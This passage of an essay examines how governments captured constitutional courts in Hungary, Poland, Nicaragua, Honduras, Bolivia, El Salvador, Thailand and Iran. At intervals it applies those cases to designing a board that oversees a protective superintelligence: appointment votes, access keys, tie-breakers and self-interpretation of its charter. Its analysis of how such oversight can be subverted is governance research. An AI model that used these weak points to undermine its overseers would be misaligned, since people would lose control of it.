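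Offices filled by a two-thirds vote can have the same effect. From January 2025 a constitutional amendment let parliament choose a chief prosecutor, who serves nine years, from outside the prosecution service. The government said this matched earlier practice. *Hungary's 14th Constitutional Amendment* (Farkas 2025) reported a widespread belief that Fidesz wanted to install a loyal successor while it still had the votes. The opposition won its own two-thirds majority in 2026 and used it to remove several judges, so the case does not show how a government with a simple majority would have coped.

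### Why every step was legal

Fidesz followed the amendment procedure throughout. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe objected in 2013 that a two-thirds majority does not free a party from the duty to seek consensus, but no rule in Hungary enforced that duty. Two-thirds of parliament's single chamber could change every protection the court had, including the nominating committee.

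That threshold was meant to require agreement between rival parties. In 2010 one alliance won about 53 percent of the party-list vote, and the electoral system gave it 68 percent of the seats, enough to meet the threshold alone. An earlier coalition had held 72 percent of the seats between 1994 and 1998 but left the cross-party committee in place, so the court had always depended partly on politicians' restraint.

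In 1995 the earlier coalition amended the constitution to require four-fifths of parliament to approve the procedure for drafting a new one. But repealing that requirement took only a two-thirds vote, and Fidesz repealed it in 2010. A charter for the overseers of a protective superintelligence could fail in the same way if one faction could gain enough votes to change how they are appointed, even if the charter protected them well from dismissal.

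## Refusing oaths and ignoring rulings: Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, 2015 to 2023

In October 2015 Law and Justice, the national-conservative party led by Jarosław Kaczyński, won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament. That was enough to pass ordinary laws but far short of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution, as Fidesz had done in Hungary. Yet within fourteen months the party's preferred candidate was president of the Constitutional Tribunal, and its choices soon made up a majority of the judges. This was possible largely because a few officials refused to perform duties that most lawyers had regarded as formalities.

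### Five seats, ten judges

The outgoing majority acted first. The Sejm elects the Tribunal's 15 judges to nine-year terms, five of which were due to end late in 2015. In June the Sejm, then led by the centrist Civic Platform, passed a new law on the Tribunal. The drafters had agreed that neutral bodies such as universities and the bar should propose candidates, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on Amendments to the Act of 25 June 2015* (2016). Parliament dropped that idea and added a clause that let the outgoing Sejm fill all five seats. It did so on October 8, 17 days before the election.

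The new Sejm first met on November 12. Three of the seats had fallen vacant six days earlier, under the old parliament, and the other two fell vacant in December.

New Tribunal judges take an oath before Poland's president. Andrzej Duda, who had won the presidency that May as Law and Justice's candidate, did not swear in any of the five judges the previous Sejm had elected. On November 25 the new Sejm declared their elections void. The Tribunal asked the Sejm not to elect anyone else before the ruling on the June law, but on December 2 the Sejm elected five other people. Duda swore in four of them at 1:30 the next morning, a few hours before the Tribunal gave its ruling.

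The Tribunal held that the right to fill a seat belongs to the parliament in office when the seat becomes vacant. Civic Platform had therefore validly filled three seats but had no right to fill the other two. The judges added that the president must swear in a properly elected judge at once. On December 9 they ruled that the new Sejm could not fill the same three seats again, since the Tribunal would then have 18 members.

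| Seats | Fell vacant | October election | December election | Who sat in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | November 6 | Valid | Invalid, because the seats were taken | The judges elected in December 2015, from December 2016 |
| Two | December 2 and 8 | Invalid, because it came too early | Valid | The judges elected in December 2015, from January 2016 |

Andrzej Rzepliński, the Tribunal's president, assigned cases to the two validly elected newcomers. He put the other three on the payroll but did not let them hear cases, which left 12 working judges.

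### Law and Justice's case

Even opponents of Law and Justice admit that Civic Platform started the dispute. *So called "Good change" in the Polish system*, a ruleoflaw.pl essay critical of the later changes, calls the October elections of judges the "original sin".

The party's government went further in a white paper defending its judicial reforms, arguing that all five October elections were invalid (Polish government, 2018). A Sejm's term ends when the next Sejm meets, on a date the president chooses, so the old Sejm's term could have ended on any day from October 25 to November 23. On October 8, the outgoing deputies therefore did not know whether they would still be in office when the first three seats fell vacant. The party could also point to 1997, when an outgoing majority left three seats for its successors to fill.

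This was a good reason for Civic Platform to wait, but a weaker one for cancelling the elections afterward, when everyone knew that the old parliament had still been in office on November 6. The government later told the European Court of Human Rights that Polish law offers no way to challenge an election by the Sejm. In *Xero Flor w Polsce sp. z o.o. v. Poland* (2021), the court observed that the government had not explained how, in that case, the new Sejm and the president could challenge the October elections.

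Law and Justice also said the Tribunal was already partisan. If all five October judges had taken their seats, judges elected under Civic Platform would have held 14 of the 15 seats. The government described the Tribunal as a "quasi-political entity" that neither side should dominate, and it showed the Venice Commission's visitors charts with the judges colored by party. Kaczyński called the whole judiciary "degenerate from top to bottom" and in need of radical change, and his party noted that the Tribunal dated from 1982, under communist rule, according to Eurozine's *Separation of powers undermined*.

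In January 2016 Prime Minister Beata Szydło proposed that parliament amend the constitution and elect a new Tribunal, with the opposition proposing eight judges and the governing party seven. The opposition refused. The Venice Commission thought that ending every judge's term early would flagrantly violate European standards, even if a constitutional majority approved it.

The complaint about partisanship had some basis in the rules. Because a simple majority elects the judges, a party that governs for two full terms can legally expect to fill about 13 of the 15 seats. But the evidence that the judges served Civic Platform is weak. Three of them had been elected with votes from the opposition at the time, and in December 2015 the Tribunal ruled against Civic Platform on two of the five seats.

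### A law that blocked its own review

On December 22, 2015, a week after receiving the bill, the Sejm passed what supporters called a repair of the Tribunal. It changed how the judges worked:

- The full bench needed 13 judges to hear a case, up from nine.
- Its decisions needed a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one.
- The Tribunal had to schedule cases in the order in which they arrived.
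- The parties needed three months' notice of a hearing, or six months before a full bench, with some exceptions.

With only 12 working judges, the full bench could not meet unless Rzepliński admitted at least one of the three disputed judges. Even then, nine of the 13 would have had to agree to strike down a law, so any five could save it. The law that set these rules took effect the day it was published, and it required challenges, including any to the law itself, to wait behind older cases.

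The government said that taking cases in order would protect people's right to a trial within a reasonable time. It also pointed to other countries whose constitutional courts use two-thirds majorities. The Venice Commission found no backlog that justified such measures. Cases took 21 months on average, and only four from 2012 and 2013 were still pending. Most of the foreign examples concerned special decisions, such as banning a political party in Germany. Poland's constitution required only "a majority of votes".

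On March 9, 2016, the 12 judges reviewed the law without following it and struck it down. Two of them, both elected by the new Sejm, had objected that the law was in force and that the Tribunal had to obey it until it ruled otherwise. Their objection had merit, because a court that may ignore any procedural rule it dislikes has few limits, but obeying this rule would have prevented the Tribunal from ever reviewing it. The Venice Commission warned that if a court had to obey such a law while reviewing it, a parliament could end constitutional review with a one-sentence law that took effect immediately.

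Szydło refused to publish the ruling. Under the constitution, the Tribunal's rulings take effect when they appear in the official journal, and the government must publish them immediately. Her office said it checked only whether the Tribunal had followed correct procedure, and this ruling lacked the required 13 signatures. The office could not name a law that allowed it to check, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Act on the Constitutional Tribunal* (2016).

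The office then withheld 21 more rulings from publication. Other courts tried to limit the damage. In April the judges of the Supreme Court resolved that the Tribunal's rulings were binding even without publication, and in August the Supreme Administrative Court applied one of them.

Parliament passed a milder law in July. It lowered the quorum to 11 and restored decisions by simple majority, but it let any four judges delay a case for up to six months and ordered Rzepliński to give the disputed judges work. The Tribunal struck down the last two provisions on August 11, and Szydło refused to publish that ruling too. Her office printed the other 21 rulings, under a clause that described them as unlawfully issued, but left out those of March and August, which concerned the Tribunal itself. Those two appeared in June 2018, after parliament had replaced both laws, with a note saying that the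 Tribunal had broken the law in issuing them.

Law and Justice had passed ordinary laws and ignored the court rulings against them. The Venice Commission concluded that parliament had assumed a power to revise the constitution without the votes required to do so.

### A new president and three new judges

The deadlock lasted until Rzepliński's term ended on December 19, 2016. In the weeks before, parliament had passed three more laws, one of which created the post of acting president of the Tribunal. On December 20 Duda gave the post to Julia Przyłębska, one of the two validly elected December judges. That day she admitted the three disputed judges to the bench.

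She also called the judges together that day to nominate a permanent president. Eight of the 14 judges present refused to vote and asked for a postponement so that the one absent judge could attend. The meeting went ahead and Duda appointed Przyłębska. *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) lists this among the serious irregularities, because presenting candidates without the support of a majority of the judges violated Poland's constitution. The Polish government replied that the election had followed the new law and that even the Tribunal's deputy president, a critic of the reforms, had recognized the result.

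In October 2017 a panel of five judges voted four to one to uphold the law that had let the disputed judges take their seats. Two of the five were among the disputed judges. The European Court of Human Rights gave that decision "little, if any, weight".

### What the Tribunal did afterward

By March 2018, judges chosen since the 2015 election held nine of the 15 seats. They would have held six without the three disputed seats, so breaking the rules had given them a majority.

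The government said the Tribunal was working as well as before. It counted 38 judgments in the first 14 months under Przyłębska and 41 in Rzepliński's last year. That is about a fifth fewer judgments per month, and the comparison understates the decline because the government was obstructing the Tribunal during Rzepliński's last year. Poland's human rights commissioner, an independent official who can challenge laws, told the European court that ordinary courts and individuals were also bringing fewer cases.

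According to the government's figures, judges elected by the new Sejm never had a majority on a panel under Rzepliński. Under Przyłębska, judges from earlier parliaments had a majority in 16 of the 38 cases, or 42 percent, which the government called generous for a group with six of the 15 seats. If every panel had five members chosen at random, a group of six would have a majority on 29 percent of panels. But the earlier judges still held eight seats when Przyłębska took over, and a group of eight would have a majority on 57 percent. Since 42 percent lies between the two, it neither proves nor disproves that she favored the new Sejm's judges. The figures also don't show which judges heard the cases that mattered most to the government.

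In 16 cases, the commissioner asked the Tribunal to exclude the disputed judges. Those judges helped decide the requests, so the commissioner withdrew several challenges to important laws. A count of a government's court victories would not include what it gains when opponents stop bringing cases.

Sadurski (2019), in *Polish Constitutional Tribunal Under PiS*, describes how the Tribunal went from actively checking the majority, to being paralyzed by successive laws, to actively supporting the government. Two sets of later rulings fit this last stage.

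On October 22, 2020, the Tribunal struck down the provision of Polish law that allowed abortion for severe and irreversible fetal defects. Nearly all of the roughly 1,100 legal abortions in Poland the year before had been on that ground. Members of parliament, mostly from Law and Justice, had asked for the ruling, which spared the party a vote on restricting abortion. Huge crowds had protested when parliament considered a ban in 2016. The Tribunal's reasoning had some precedent, since it had held in 1997 that the constitution protects life before birth. But the judges in the three disputed seats voted in the case, and the two dissenters included Piotr Pszczółkowski, a former Law and Justice deputy.

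In 2021 the Tribunal turned to EU law. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that Polish courts could examine whether other judges had been properly appointed, and it had ordered Poland to suspend a new disciplinary chamber for judges. In July the Tribunal held that such interim orders did not bind Poland. In October, at the prime minister's request, it declared parts of the EU treaties, as the EU court interpreted them, incompatible with the Polish constitution. The government had long argued that a nation's constitutional identity limits EU power, and it cited Germany's constitutional court, which had said much the same in 2009. More immediately, the Polish rulings protected the government's own judicial appointments from review.

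### Judgments from outside

The first European ruling on the Tribunal's membership came from a case brought by Xero Flor, a company that grows turf. The company wanted full compensation for damage by wild boar and deer, and it complained to the Tribunal about the rules that reduced the payment. In July 2017 a panel dismissed the case by three votes to two. The panel included Mariusz Muszyński, a judge whose appointment was disputed.

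In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland had clearly broken its own law in electing Muszyński, that the breach concerned a fundamental rule of appointment, and that Polish courts had offered no remedy. It therefore held that Xero Flor had been denied a "tribunal established by law". The court awarded the company 3,418 euros for legal costs but no compensation for the turf.

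Przyłębska called the judgment a gross violation of the law and said it would have no effect in Poland, according to The Star's *European rights ruling opens way for challenges to Poland's top court* (2021). In November 2021 the Tribunal ruled that the European Convention on Human Rights was incompatible with Poland's constitution insofar as it let the court in Strasbourg assess the election of the Tribunal's judges.

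The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on December 18, 2025, two years after Law and Justice lost power, that the 2021 rulings had violated the primacy of EU law. It held that a member state cannot use its constitutional identity to escape values it accepted on joining, such as judicial independence. It also held that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal under EU law, because the appointments of the three judges and of Przyłębska were flawed. A former Law and Justice prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation" that aimed to deprive Poland of its sovereignty, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025).

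Both courts agreed with the Tribunal's December 2015 rulings about who had been validly elected, but neither could seat the October judges or remove the people who had taken their places. The later judgment came ten years after the disputed elections, which is longer than a judge's full term.

### The oath and the official journal

The constitution protected the Tribunal's judges from dismissal, gave them long, non-renewable terms and made their rulings final. Law and Justice largely worked around these protections by refusing to perform two routine acts.

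The judges' oath comes from an ordinary law, and Poland's constitution does not mention it. The Venice Commission called the oath's function "primarily ceremonial", and the Tribunal held that the president had no choice about accepting it. But no one else could accept the oath in Duda's place, and no court could force him to. His refusal therefore worked as a veto over appointments, a power the constitution had not given him. The Venice Commission compared the case with *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which a new American administration withheld the signed commission of William Marbury, a judge whom the previous president had appointed. The US Supreme Court held that this was illegal but that it lacked the power to order delivery, and Marbury never took office.

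Control over publication in the official journal gave the prime minister a similar veto over rulings, even those the government favored. After the abortion ruling brought mass protests, the government waited three months to publish it, although nobody in the government claimed the Tribunal had used the wrong procedure.

Both gaps are easy to close in law. A judge's term could begin on election, with the oath as a ceremony afterward. In Germany a constitutional ruling takes effect when the court delivers it, and in Belgium publication is automatic and depends only on the court, as the Venice Commission noted. Such rules would have given officials and lower courts less excuse for ignoring the rulings, though they would not have forced Szydło's government to respect them.

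Overseers of a protective superintelligence would depend on many more routine acts than the Tribunal did. Someone would have to issue a new overseer's access key, and someone might have to enter the board's instructions into the machine. Either could refuse, as Duda and Szydło did. Automating these steps would prevent such refusals, but it would also remove a defense. Rzepliński kept the disputed judges off the bench for a year by refusing to assign them cases, and an automatic system that recognized whoever parliament had elected last would have admitted them on the first day.

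## Courts that lifted term limits and dissolved parties

Poland's captured Tribunal spared the governing party a vote on abortion. Presidents in Latin America have wanted friendly judges to let them stay in office, which is a bigger favor. Thailand's Constitutional Court, which no elected government controls, has removed five prime ministers since 2008.

### What a court is worth

In *Abusive Judicial Review*, Landau and Dixon (2020) describe judges who intentionally use their power over the constitution to attack democracy. They define democracy as a minimum of free and fair elections, with enough independent checks on the elected government to keep those elections fair. A ruling counts as abusive only if it harms that minimum and the judges intend the harm. This excludes rulings that merely favor one party, and harmful rulings by judges who honestly misread the law or the danger.

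A president gains by acting through judges because people presume that court rulings are legitimate. Opposition parties often obey rulings they detest. Foreign governments might punish a president who ignores a term limit, but they hesitate when a court has lifted it.

Abusive review is weak when a court approves what politicians have already done, and strong when the judges themselves remove a democratic protection, often because the government lacks the votes to do it. Venezuela's Supreme Court moved from the weak form to the strong one. Hugo Chávez's allies packed the court in 2004, and it did not rule against the national government once between 2005 and 2014. After the opposition won parliament in December 2015, the judges held parliament in contempt over three disputed seats, voided its laws and let the president pass a budget without it. In March 2017 they claimed parliament's powers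 for themselves or any body they chose.

That last ruling went too far to be useful to the government. The attorney general, until then a loyalist, denounced it, the United States sanctioned the judges, and the court withdrew part of it. In Senegal, five judges whom President Abdoulaye Wade had appointed let him seek a third term in 2012, and voters then defeated him. A captured court is most useful to a government while it still appears independent, so a careful government will leave the court's powers intact and accept losing some cases.

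Landau and Dixon suggest that where democracy is fragile, designers may be safer with a weaker court, because a strong one is a "loaded weapon" for whoever captures it. That advice hardly suits the oversight of a protective superintelligence, since a board too weak to be worth capturing would also be too weak to control the system.

### Permission to run again

In Nicaragua, a 1995 amendment barred presidents from serving consecutive terms or more than two in a lifetime. Daniel Ortega had governed in the 1980s and returned to office in 2007, so both limits barred him from serving the next term. He lacked the votes in congress to change them. His allies went to the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, which held in October 2009 that the amendment violated fundamental rights and was therefore unconstitutional.

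The chamber had six members, three of them from the opposition. The court's president sent formal notice of the vote after business hours, and only judges from Ortega's party heard about it in time. Government supporters replaced the three absent judges, and the decision was unanimous. Ortega won in 2011, and his party won enough seats to remove the term limit from the constitution, which it did in 2014. Before the 2021 election, the police arrested seven people who hoped to run against him. In 2025, a constitutional reform made his wife co-president.

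Honduras had a harder obstacle, because its original 1982 constitution contained a clause banning presidential re-election, forbade amending that clause, and punished officials who proposed doing so. In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya, and his opponents in both traditional parties used the clause as their legal pretext, as Marsteintredet recounts. In 2015 one of those parties, the National Party, held the presidency and wanted to remove the clause. The Venice Commission's *Report on Term-Limits Part I* records that 15 members of congress, almost all from that party, brought one suit and a former president, Rafael Callejas, brought another.

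The constitutional chamber granted both in April 2015, holding that the ban and the penalties violated political rights and free expression. Landau (2015) observed in *Honduras* that the country went from some of the world's toughest term limits to none. The free-expression argument had some force against the penalties, but I-CONnect's *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* pointed out that it gave no reason to strike down the ban itself.

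In December 2012 congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the chamber's five judges after they ruled against a police law. Their replacements were on the chamber when it lifted the ban, and by then Hernández was president. He won a second term in 2017 after a count so disputed that the head of the Organization of American States called for a new election. Yet the opposition won in 2021, and Landau and Dixon consider Honduras a less clear case of abuse than Nicaragua. Several politicians involved in the 2014 suit still hold powerful positions in the congress elected for 2026 to 2029, according to the Honduran research center CESPAD (2026).

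Bolivia's court helped Evo Morales three times. In 2013 it ruled that his first term did not count toward the term limit because it began before the 2009 constitution. In 2015 it let him seek a further term by referendum instead of through a constituent assembly, but he narrowly lost the referendum in February 2016. In November 2017 the judges struck down the limit anyway. They reasoned that the American Convention on Human Rights overrides the constitution, and that its permitted grounds for restricting the right to run for office, such as age and nationality, do not include having already been president.

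Bolivians elect these judges, but from lists that congress draws up, and Morales's party dominated congress. Four of the seven judges elected in 2011 had held posts in his administration. Congress later removed three judges who had ruled against the government.

Morales ran in October 2019 and claimed victory. He resigned within three weeks amid protests, fraud accusations that he denied, and pressure from the army. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, rejected the treaty argument in *Unlimited Presidential Reelection Violates the Convention and the American Declaration* (2021). It held that there is no human right to unlimited re-election and that allowing it breaches the treaty. Two of the seven judges dissented.

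Bolivia's court changed its position in December 2023, ruling that nobody may serve more than two terms, consecutive or not, which barred Morales from the 2025 election. The new reading fits the constitution better, but it may also have served President Luis Arce. He was fighting Morales for control of their party, and the judges had just extended their own expired terms, which his government tolerated.

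On May 1, 2021, the first day of El Salvador's new legislature, President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber and installed replacements that night. They accused the old judges of endangering lives by blocking emergency measures during the pandemic. Four months later, the new chamber let Bukele seek a second consecutive term.

The constitution bars anyone who was president in "the immediately preceding period". Earlier judges had taken this to mean the term before the one the candidate is seeking. The new judges counted back from the term in which the candidate is running, so the ban applied to Bukele's predecessor. They also required Bukele to leave office six months before the new term, and he took leave in December 2023.

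Bukele won about 85 percent of the vote in 2024, helped by a crackdown on gangs that had sharply cut the murder rate. In July 2025 the legislature abolished the limit on re-election and lengthened the term from five years to six. His supporters argued that other elected officials could already run as often as they liked and that voters should decide. The Inter-American Court had defined unlimited re-election as more than two consecutive terms, which the 2021 ruling did not allow but the 2025 amendment did.

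### Colombia's refusal

Colombia's Constitutional Court faced the same question in 2010. Álvaro Uribe was a popular president in his second term, and his supporters had collected millions of signatures for a referendum on allowing a third. The court had accepted an amendment permitting a second term in 2005, but this time it stopped the referendum by seven votes to two, partly because the signature campaign had broken spending rules. It also held that a third term would give one president so much influence over the bodies meant to check him that the change would replace the constitution instead of amending it. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

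The Colombian judges relied on the doctrine that an amendment can be unconstitutional, which Nicaragua's judges had used a few months earlier. Like the Nicaraguan judges, they stretched the law, since Colombia's constitution lets the court review amendments only for errors of procedure. So the doctrine does not explain why Colombia's court protected a term limit and Nicaragua's lifted one.

How the judges are appointed explains more. The president, the Supreme Court and the highest administrative court each draw up the lists for a third of the seats on Colombia's Constitutional Court, and the Senate chooses from them. Uribe's coalition controlled the Senate, but it had to pick most judges from lists that other judges had written. Both dissenters in 2010 came from Uribe's lists.

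### Thailand: insulated from voters

On paper, Thailand's Constitutional Court is well insulated. Its nine judges each serve a single seven-year term, and the prime minister has no say in choosing them. Three come from the Supreme Court and two from the Supreme Administrative Court, while a committee made up largely of senior judges and nominees of independent agencies selects the other four.

All nine need the Senate's approval, however, and Thai voters don't elect the Senate. After the army took power in 2014, the generals chose an assembly to do the Senate's work, and from 2019 to 2024 people they had picked filled the Senate's 250 seats. Since 2024, candidates from 20 occupational groups have chosen 200 senators from among themselves. The court is therefore well protected from elected politicians but much less protected from the people who approve its members.

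| Year | Who lost | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Prime Minister Samak Sundaravej | Took payment for hosting a television cooking show |
| 2008 | People Power Party and Prime Minister Somchai Wongsawat | A party executive's electoral fraud |
| 2014 | Prime Minister Yingluck Shinawatra | Improper transfer of a security official |
| 2019 | Thai Raksa Chart party | Nominated the king's sister for prime minister |
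| 2020 | Future Forward party | Took an illegal loan from its leader |
| 2024 | Move Forward party | Campaigned to change the royal defamation law |
| 2024 | Prime Minister Srettha Thavisin | Appointed a minister who had been in jail |
| 2025 | Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra | Breached ethics in a phone call with Cambodia's former leader |

All five prime ministers came from the family of Thaksin Shinawatra, the populist whom the army overthrew in 2006, or had its backing. Future Forward and its successor, Move Forward, had no tie to him but wanted to curb the army and reform the law protecting the monarchy. Move Forward won the most seats in 2023. The court unanimously dissolved it and banned its executives from politics for ten years, according to ABC News' *Thai court dissolves progressive Move Forward Party*.

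The court's defense is that it enforces the constitution and statutes as written, in cases that others bring. The Election Commission applied to dissolve Move Forward under a clause of the political parties law cited in the Thai Constitutional Court's *Ruling No. 20/2567* (2024), and the judges considered the campaign an attempt to overthrow the constitutional monarchy. Thirty-six senators started the case against Paetongtarn, citing the constitution's integrity and ethics requirements, according to the court's *Press Release 32/2025* (2025). Many of the underlying facts are not in doubt. Samak hosted the show, and Paetongtarn made the call, though she said she was only trying to calm a border dispute.

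Critics reply that one side wrote the rules. A committee appointed by the generals drafted the 2017 constitution. Voters approved it in a referendum, but the authorities had restricted campaigning against it. The ethics standards used to remove Srettha and Paetongtarn from office are vaguer than an ordinary law, and the constitution requires the court to write them jointly with other independent agencies. Chaitawat Tulathon, Move Forward's leader, denied any plot against the monarchy and warned that the ruling could turn Thailand's democracy into another kind of regime, according to Global Voices' *In a blow to democracy, Thai court dissolves main opposition party* (2024).

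Landau and Dixon wrote before the 2024 and 2025 cases and did not classify the court's behavior as clearly abusive. They thought the earlier rulings had harmed democracy by helping to justify military rule. But the judges may have sincerely believed that Thaksin was the greater threat, since elected populists elsewhere have dismantled checks on their own power. Most of the people who brought the early cases belonged to what the political scientist Duncan McCargo calls the "network monarchy", an alliance of military, bureaucratic and business elites loyal to the king. This alliance kept losing elections to Thaksin.

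### Rules and patrons

A single ruling rarely shows whether a court is enforcing a strict rule or protecting its patrons, because a court doing either can reach the same decision. Pairs of similar cases are more informative, and Thailand has several.

- In 2021 the court let a minister in the army-backed government keep his post despite a heroin conviction in Australia, because only Thai convictions counted. In 2024 it removed Srettha by five votes to four for appointing a lawyer who had served six months for contempt of court. The cases turned on different clauses, one on convictions and the other on integrity.
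- In 2008 the court dissolved the People Power Party for one executive's offense. In 2010 it dismissed a case against the Democrats, the Shinawatras' main rivals, because the Election Commission had filed it late.
- In 2006 an earlier bench annulled an election that Thaksin's party had won, partly because officials had placed voting booths so that others could see the ballots. In September 2026 the court found that ballots with printed barcodes had not violated secrecy, according to Reuters' *Thai court dismisses petition challenging legality of 2026 election* (2026). It thus upheld the election that kept Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul, a rival of the Shinawatras, in office. A code that might identify a voter is arguably less serious than an exposed booth.

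The court also ruled on a term limit. The constitution allows a prime minister eight years in office, and Prayut Chan-o-cha, the general who led the 2014 coup, had served eight years by August 2022. The judges ruled, six to three, that his time in office counted only from April 2017, when the constitution took effect. Bolivia's court had excluded Morales's first term for the same reason.

Each difference has a legal explanation, but the explanations keep favoring the same side. Thailand had eight prime ministers between February 2008 and September 2026, not counting acting ones. The court removed all five from the Shinawatra camp and none of the other three. A random choice of five from the eight would produce that result one time in 56. The Shinawatra governments may have broken more rules, and their opponents certainly filed many petitions, so this is evidence of a pattern but not of a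 motive.

Rulings against a court's patrons would be better evidence of independence, provided the patrons lost something as a result. Thairath's *Majority Decision of the Constitutional Court* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Thai court cleared two Shinawatra-era ministers of interfering in an investigation into collusion in the Senate election. Both had already left office, so the acquittals did little harm to their opponents. A ruling that unseated Anutin or annulled the Senate election would have been much stronger evidence. Colombia's court made a ruling of this kind when it ended the presidency of a man whose coalition had voted for its judges.

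Judges in four countries got around term limits, even though a term limit is about as precise as a constitutional rule can be. But they had to do it in public, with arguments outsiders could check against the text. Outsiders find it harder to tell whether judges are applying a standard such as "evident integrity" or using it as a pretext. If the charter of a board overseeing a superintelligence let someone remove members for being "unfit", the remaining members would have the same trouble judging every removal.

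## Choosing who may stand for election: Iran's Guardian Council

Iran's Guardian Council usually acts before the vote, by deciding who may appear on the ballot, whereas Thailand's Constitutional Court has removed politicians whom voters had already chosen. Before the 2021 presidential election, the council rejected a former president, a former speaker of parliament and the sitting first vice president.

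### Who sits on the Council

The Supreme Leader appoints six clerics who specialize in Islamic law to the 12-member Council. Parliament elects the other six members, who are lawyers, but may choose only from names that the head of the judiciary puts forward. The Leader appoints the head of the judiciary, which limits the indirect say that voters have through parliament. Members serve six years and may serve again. Ahmad Jannati, a cleric who became the Council's secretary in 1992, still held the post three decades later.

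Parliament must send every law it passes to the Council, which has ten days to review it and may ask for ten more. Under Article 96, as translated in Constitute Project's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) 1979 (rev. 1989)*, all 12 members vote on whether a law agrees with the constitution, but only the six clerics vote on whether it agrees with Islam, so four of them can block any law. If a hostile parliament managed to fill all six lawyers' seats with allies, those allies could keep the Council from declaring a law unconstitutional, which takes seven votes, but the clerics could still reject it as un-Islamic.

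The Council rarely explains a rejection beyond a phrase such as "contradicts the principles of the šariʿa", according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Guardian Council*. It did explain its rejection of a 2002 bill to limit torture and forced confessions. The Council objected that the bill would restrict judges' authority to decide which confessions to accept, Human Rights Watch reported.

The Council eventually approves most laws, often after parliament has changed them. According to Iran Data Portal's *The Guardian Council*, the Council eventually approved 76 percent of the laws passed by the reformist-controlled parliament of 2000 to 2004, compared with 86 percent for all other parliaments between 1980 and mid-2015 combined. The gap could reflect political bias, or reformists may have passed more laws that really did conflict with Iran's religious constitution.

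### The Expediency Council

In its first years the Council obstructed the revolution's leaders. It rejected laws that would have redistributed farmland, because its clerics held that Islamic law protects private property. Khomeini, then the Leader, considered the laws essential. In October 1981 he allowed parliament to override Islamic rules in an emergency by an absolute majority. In January 1982 he raised the requirement to two-thirds to satisfy the Council, but it continued to obstruct legislation.

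In January 1988 Khomeini declared that the state could set aside any Islamic rule, even those on prayer, fasting and pilgrimage, if its interests required it. A month later he created the Expediency Council to judge what those interests were. The Guardian Council's six clerics also sat on the new body, where they judged bills by the interest of the state, so they could approve a bill there that they had rejected on the Guardian Council as contrary to Islamic law.

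A 1989 revision added the Expediency Council to the constitution. When the Guardian Council rejects a bill, parliament can amend it or insist on it, in which case the Expediency Council decides. The revision also gave the Leader an express power to dismiss the Guardian Council's clerics, whom he could previously only appoint.

This ended the paralysis but gave the final decision to the Leader's appointees. A deadlocked board of overseers for a protective superintelligence would also need a tie-breaker, and whoever appointed the tie-breaker would control the board's hardest decisions.

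### What "supervising" means

Article 99 gives the Council "the responsibility of supervising" elections for parliament, the presidency and the Assembly of Experts, as well as referendums. The article does not mention candidates. A 1983 election law described this supervision as general and covering all phases of an election.

In May 1991 Gholamreza Rezvani, a Council member who headed its election committee, wrote to the Council asking it to interpret Article 99. Ten days later the Council answered that its supervision covered every stage, including "confirming or rejecting the qualifications of candidates", according to Iran Data Portal's *Interpretation of Article 99* (1991). The power to approve or reject every candidate is called approbatory supervision. The Council's interpretations are as binding as the constitution, so its answer enlarged its own powers. Any custodial body that has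 the final say on its own charter could enlarge its powers in the same way.

The Council had kept people off the ballot before. Chisaka (2020), in *The Candidate Screening in Iran's Parliamentary Elections, 1984-2012*, used Iranian newspapers to trace which candidates it excluded. In 1984 the Council rejected Mehdi Bazargan, the first prime minister after the revolution, and several of his liberal allies. After the 1991 interpretation, it also began to reject people from the revolution's mainstream.

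The Council first used its new power on a large scale in the 1992 parliamentary election, when it rejected 1,110 of 3,150 candidates. The main losers belonged to the Islamic Left, which held a majority in the outgoing parliament and lost it in the election. Some of them had opposed making Ali Khamenei the Leader after Khomeini's death in 1989. The Council even rejected Ebrahim Asgharzadeh, a former Revolutionary Guard commander who had helped lead the students who seized the American embassy in 1979.

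Criticizing approbatory supervision could then count against a candidate. After the Council rejected members of one left-wing party in 1996, the party's newspaper complained that the Council had treated their opposition to approbatory supervision as opposition to the constitution. The Council's position was consistent, since its interpretation had the force of the constitution, but it also served the Council's own interests.

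Parliament wrote approbatory supervision into the election law in 1995, so reformists tried to limit it by statute after Mohammad Khatami, a reformist, won the presidency in 1997 and his allies won parliament in 2000. Chisaka describes a 2001 bill that would have restricted the Council to four official sources of information about candidates, because reformists thought its other sources were biased. A later bill, part of a package from Khatami, would have made the Council reinstate rejected candidates unless it had legal grounds for excluding them. Both bills, like all legislation, needed the Council's approval, and it vetoed them. If parliament had insisted, the Leader's appointees on the Expediency Council would have decided. Khatami withdrew his bill in 2004.

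### The case for vetting and the case against

Defenders of vetting begin with Khomeini's doctrine of rule by the jurist. On this view, elections let people choose who will serve an Islamic state, so candidates have to accept that state. Leader.ir's *Constitutional Guardian Council must act without preservations* reports a speech in which Ali Khamenei made the practical case. He asked how anyone who had little belief in the system and was more loyal to foreigners than to Iran could be allowed to make its laws or run its government. He also said every solid political system has a body to watch over its principles, and he told the Council to keep political preferences out of its decisions.

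The comparison with other countries has some merit. Germany's constitutional court can ban parties that try to abolish democracy, and few Germans consider that a seizure of power. Supporters can also argue that a supervisor who is only allowed to observe cannot stop a candidate who lies about his qualifications.

One can defend vetting without relying on the Leader's religious authority. *The Strategy of Approbatory Supervision*, an article by two public lawyers at a university in Tehran, finds too little basis for treating the Council's election work as part of the jurist's guardianship. It still concludes that approbatory supervision is the right reading of the law.

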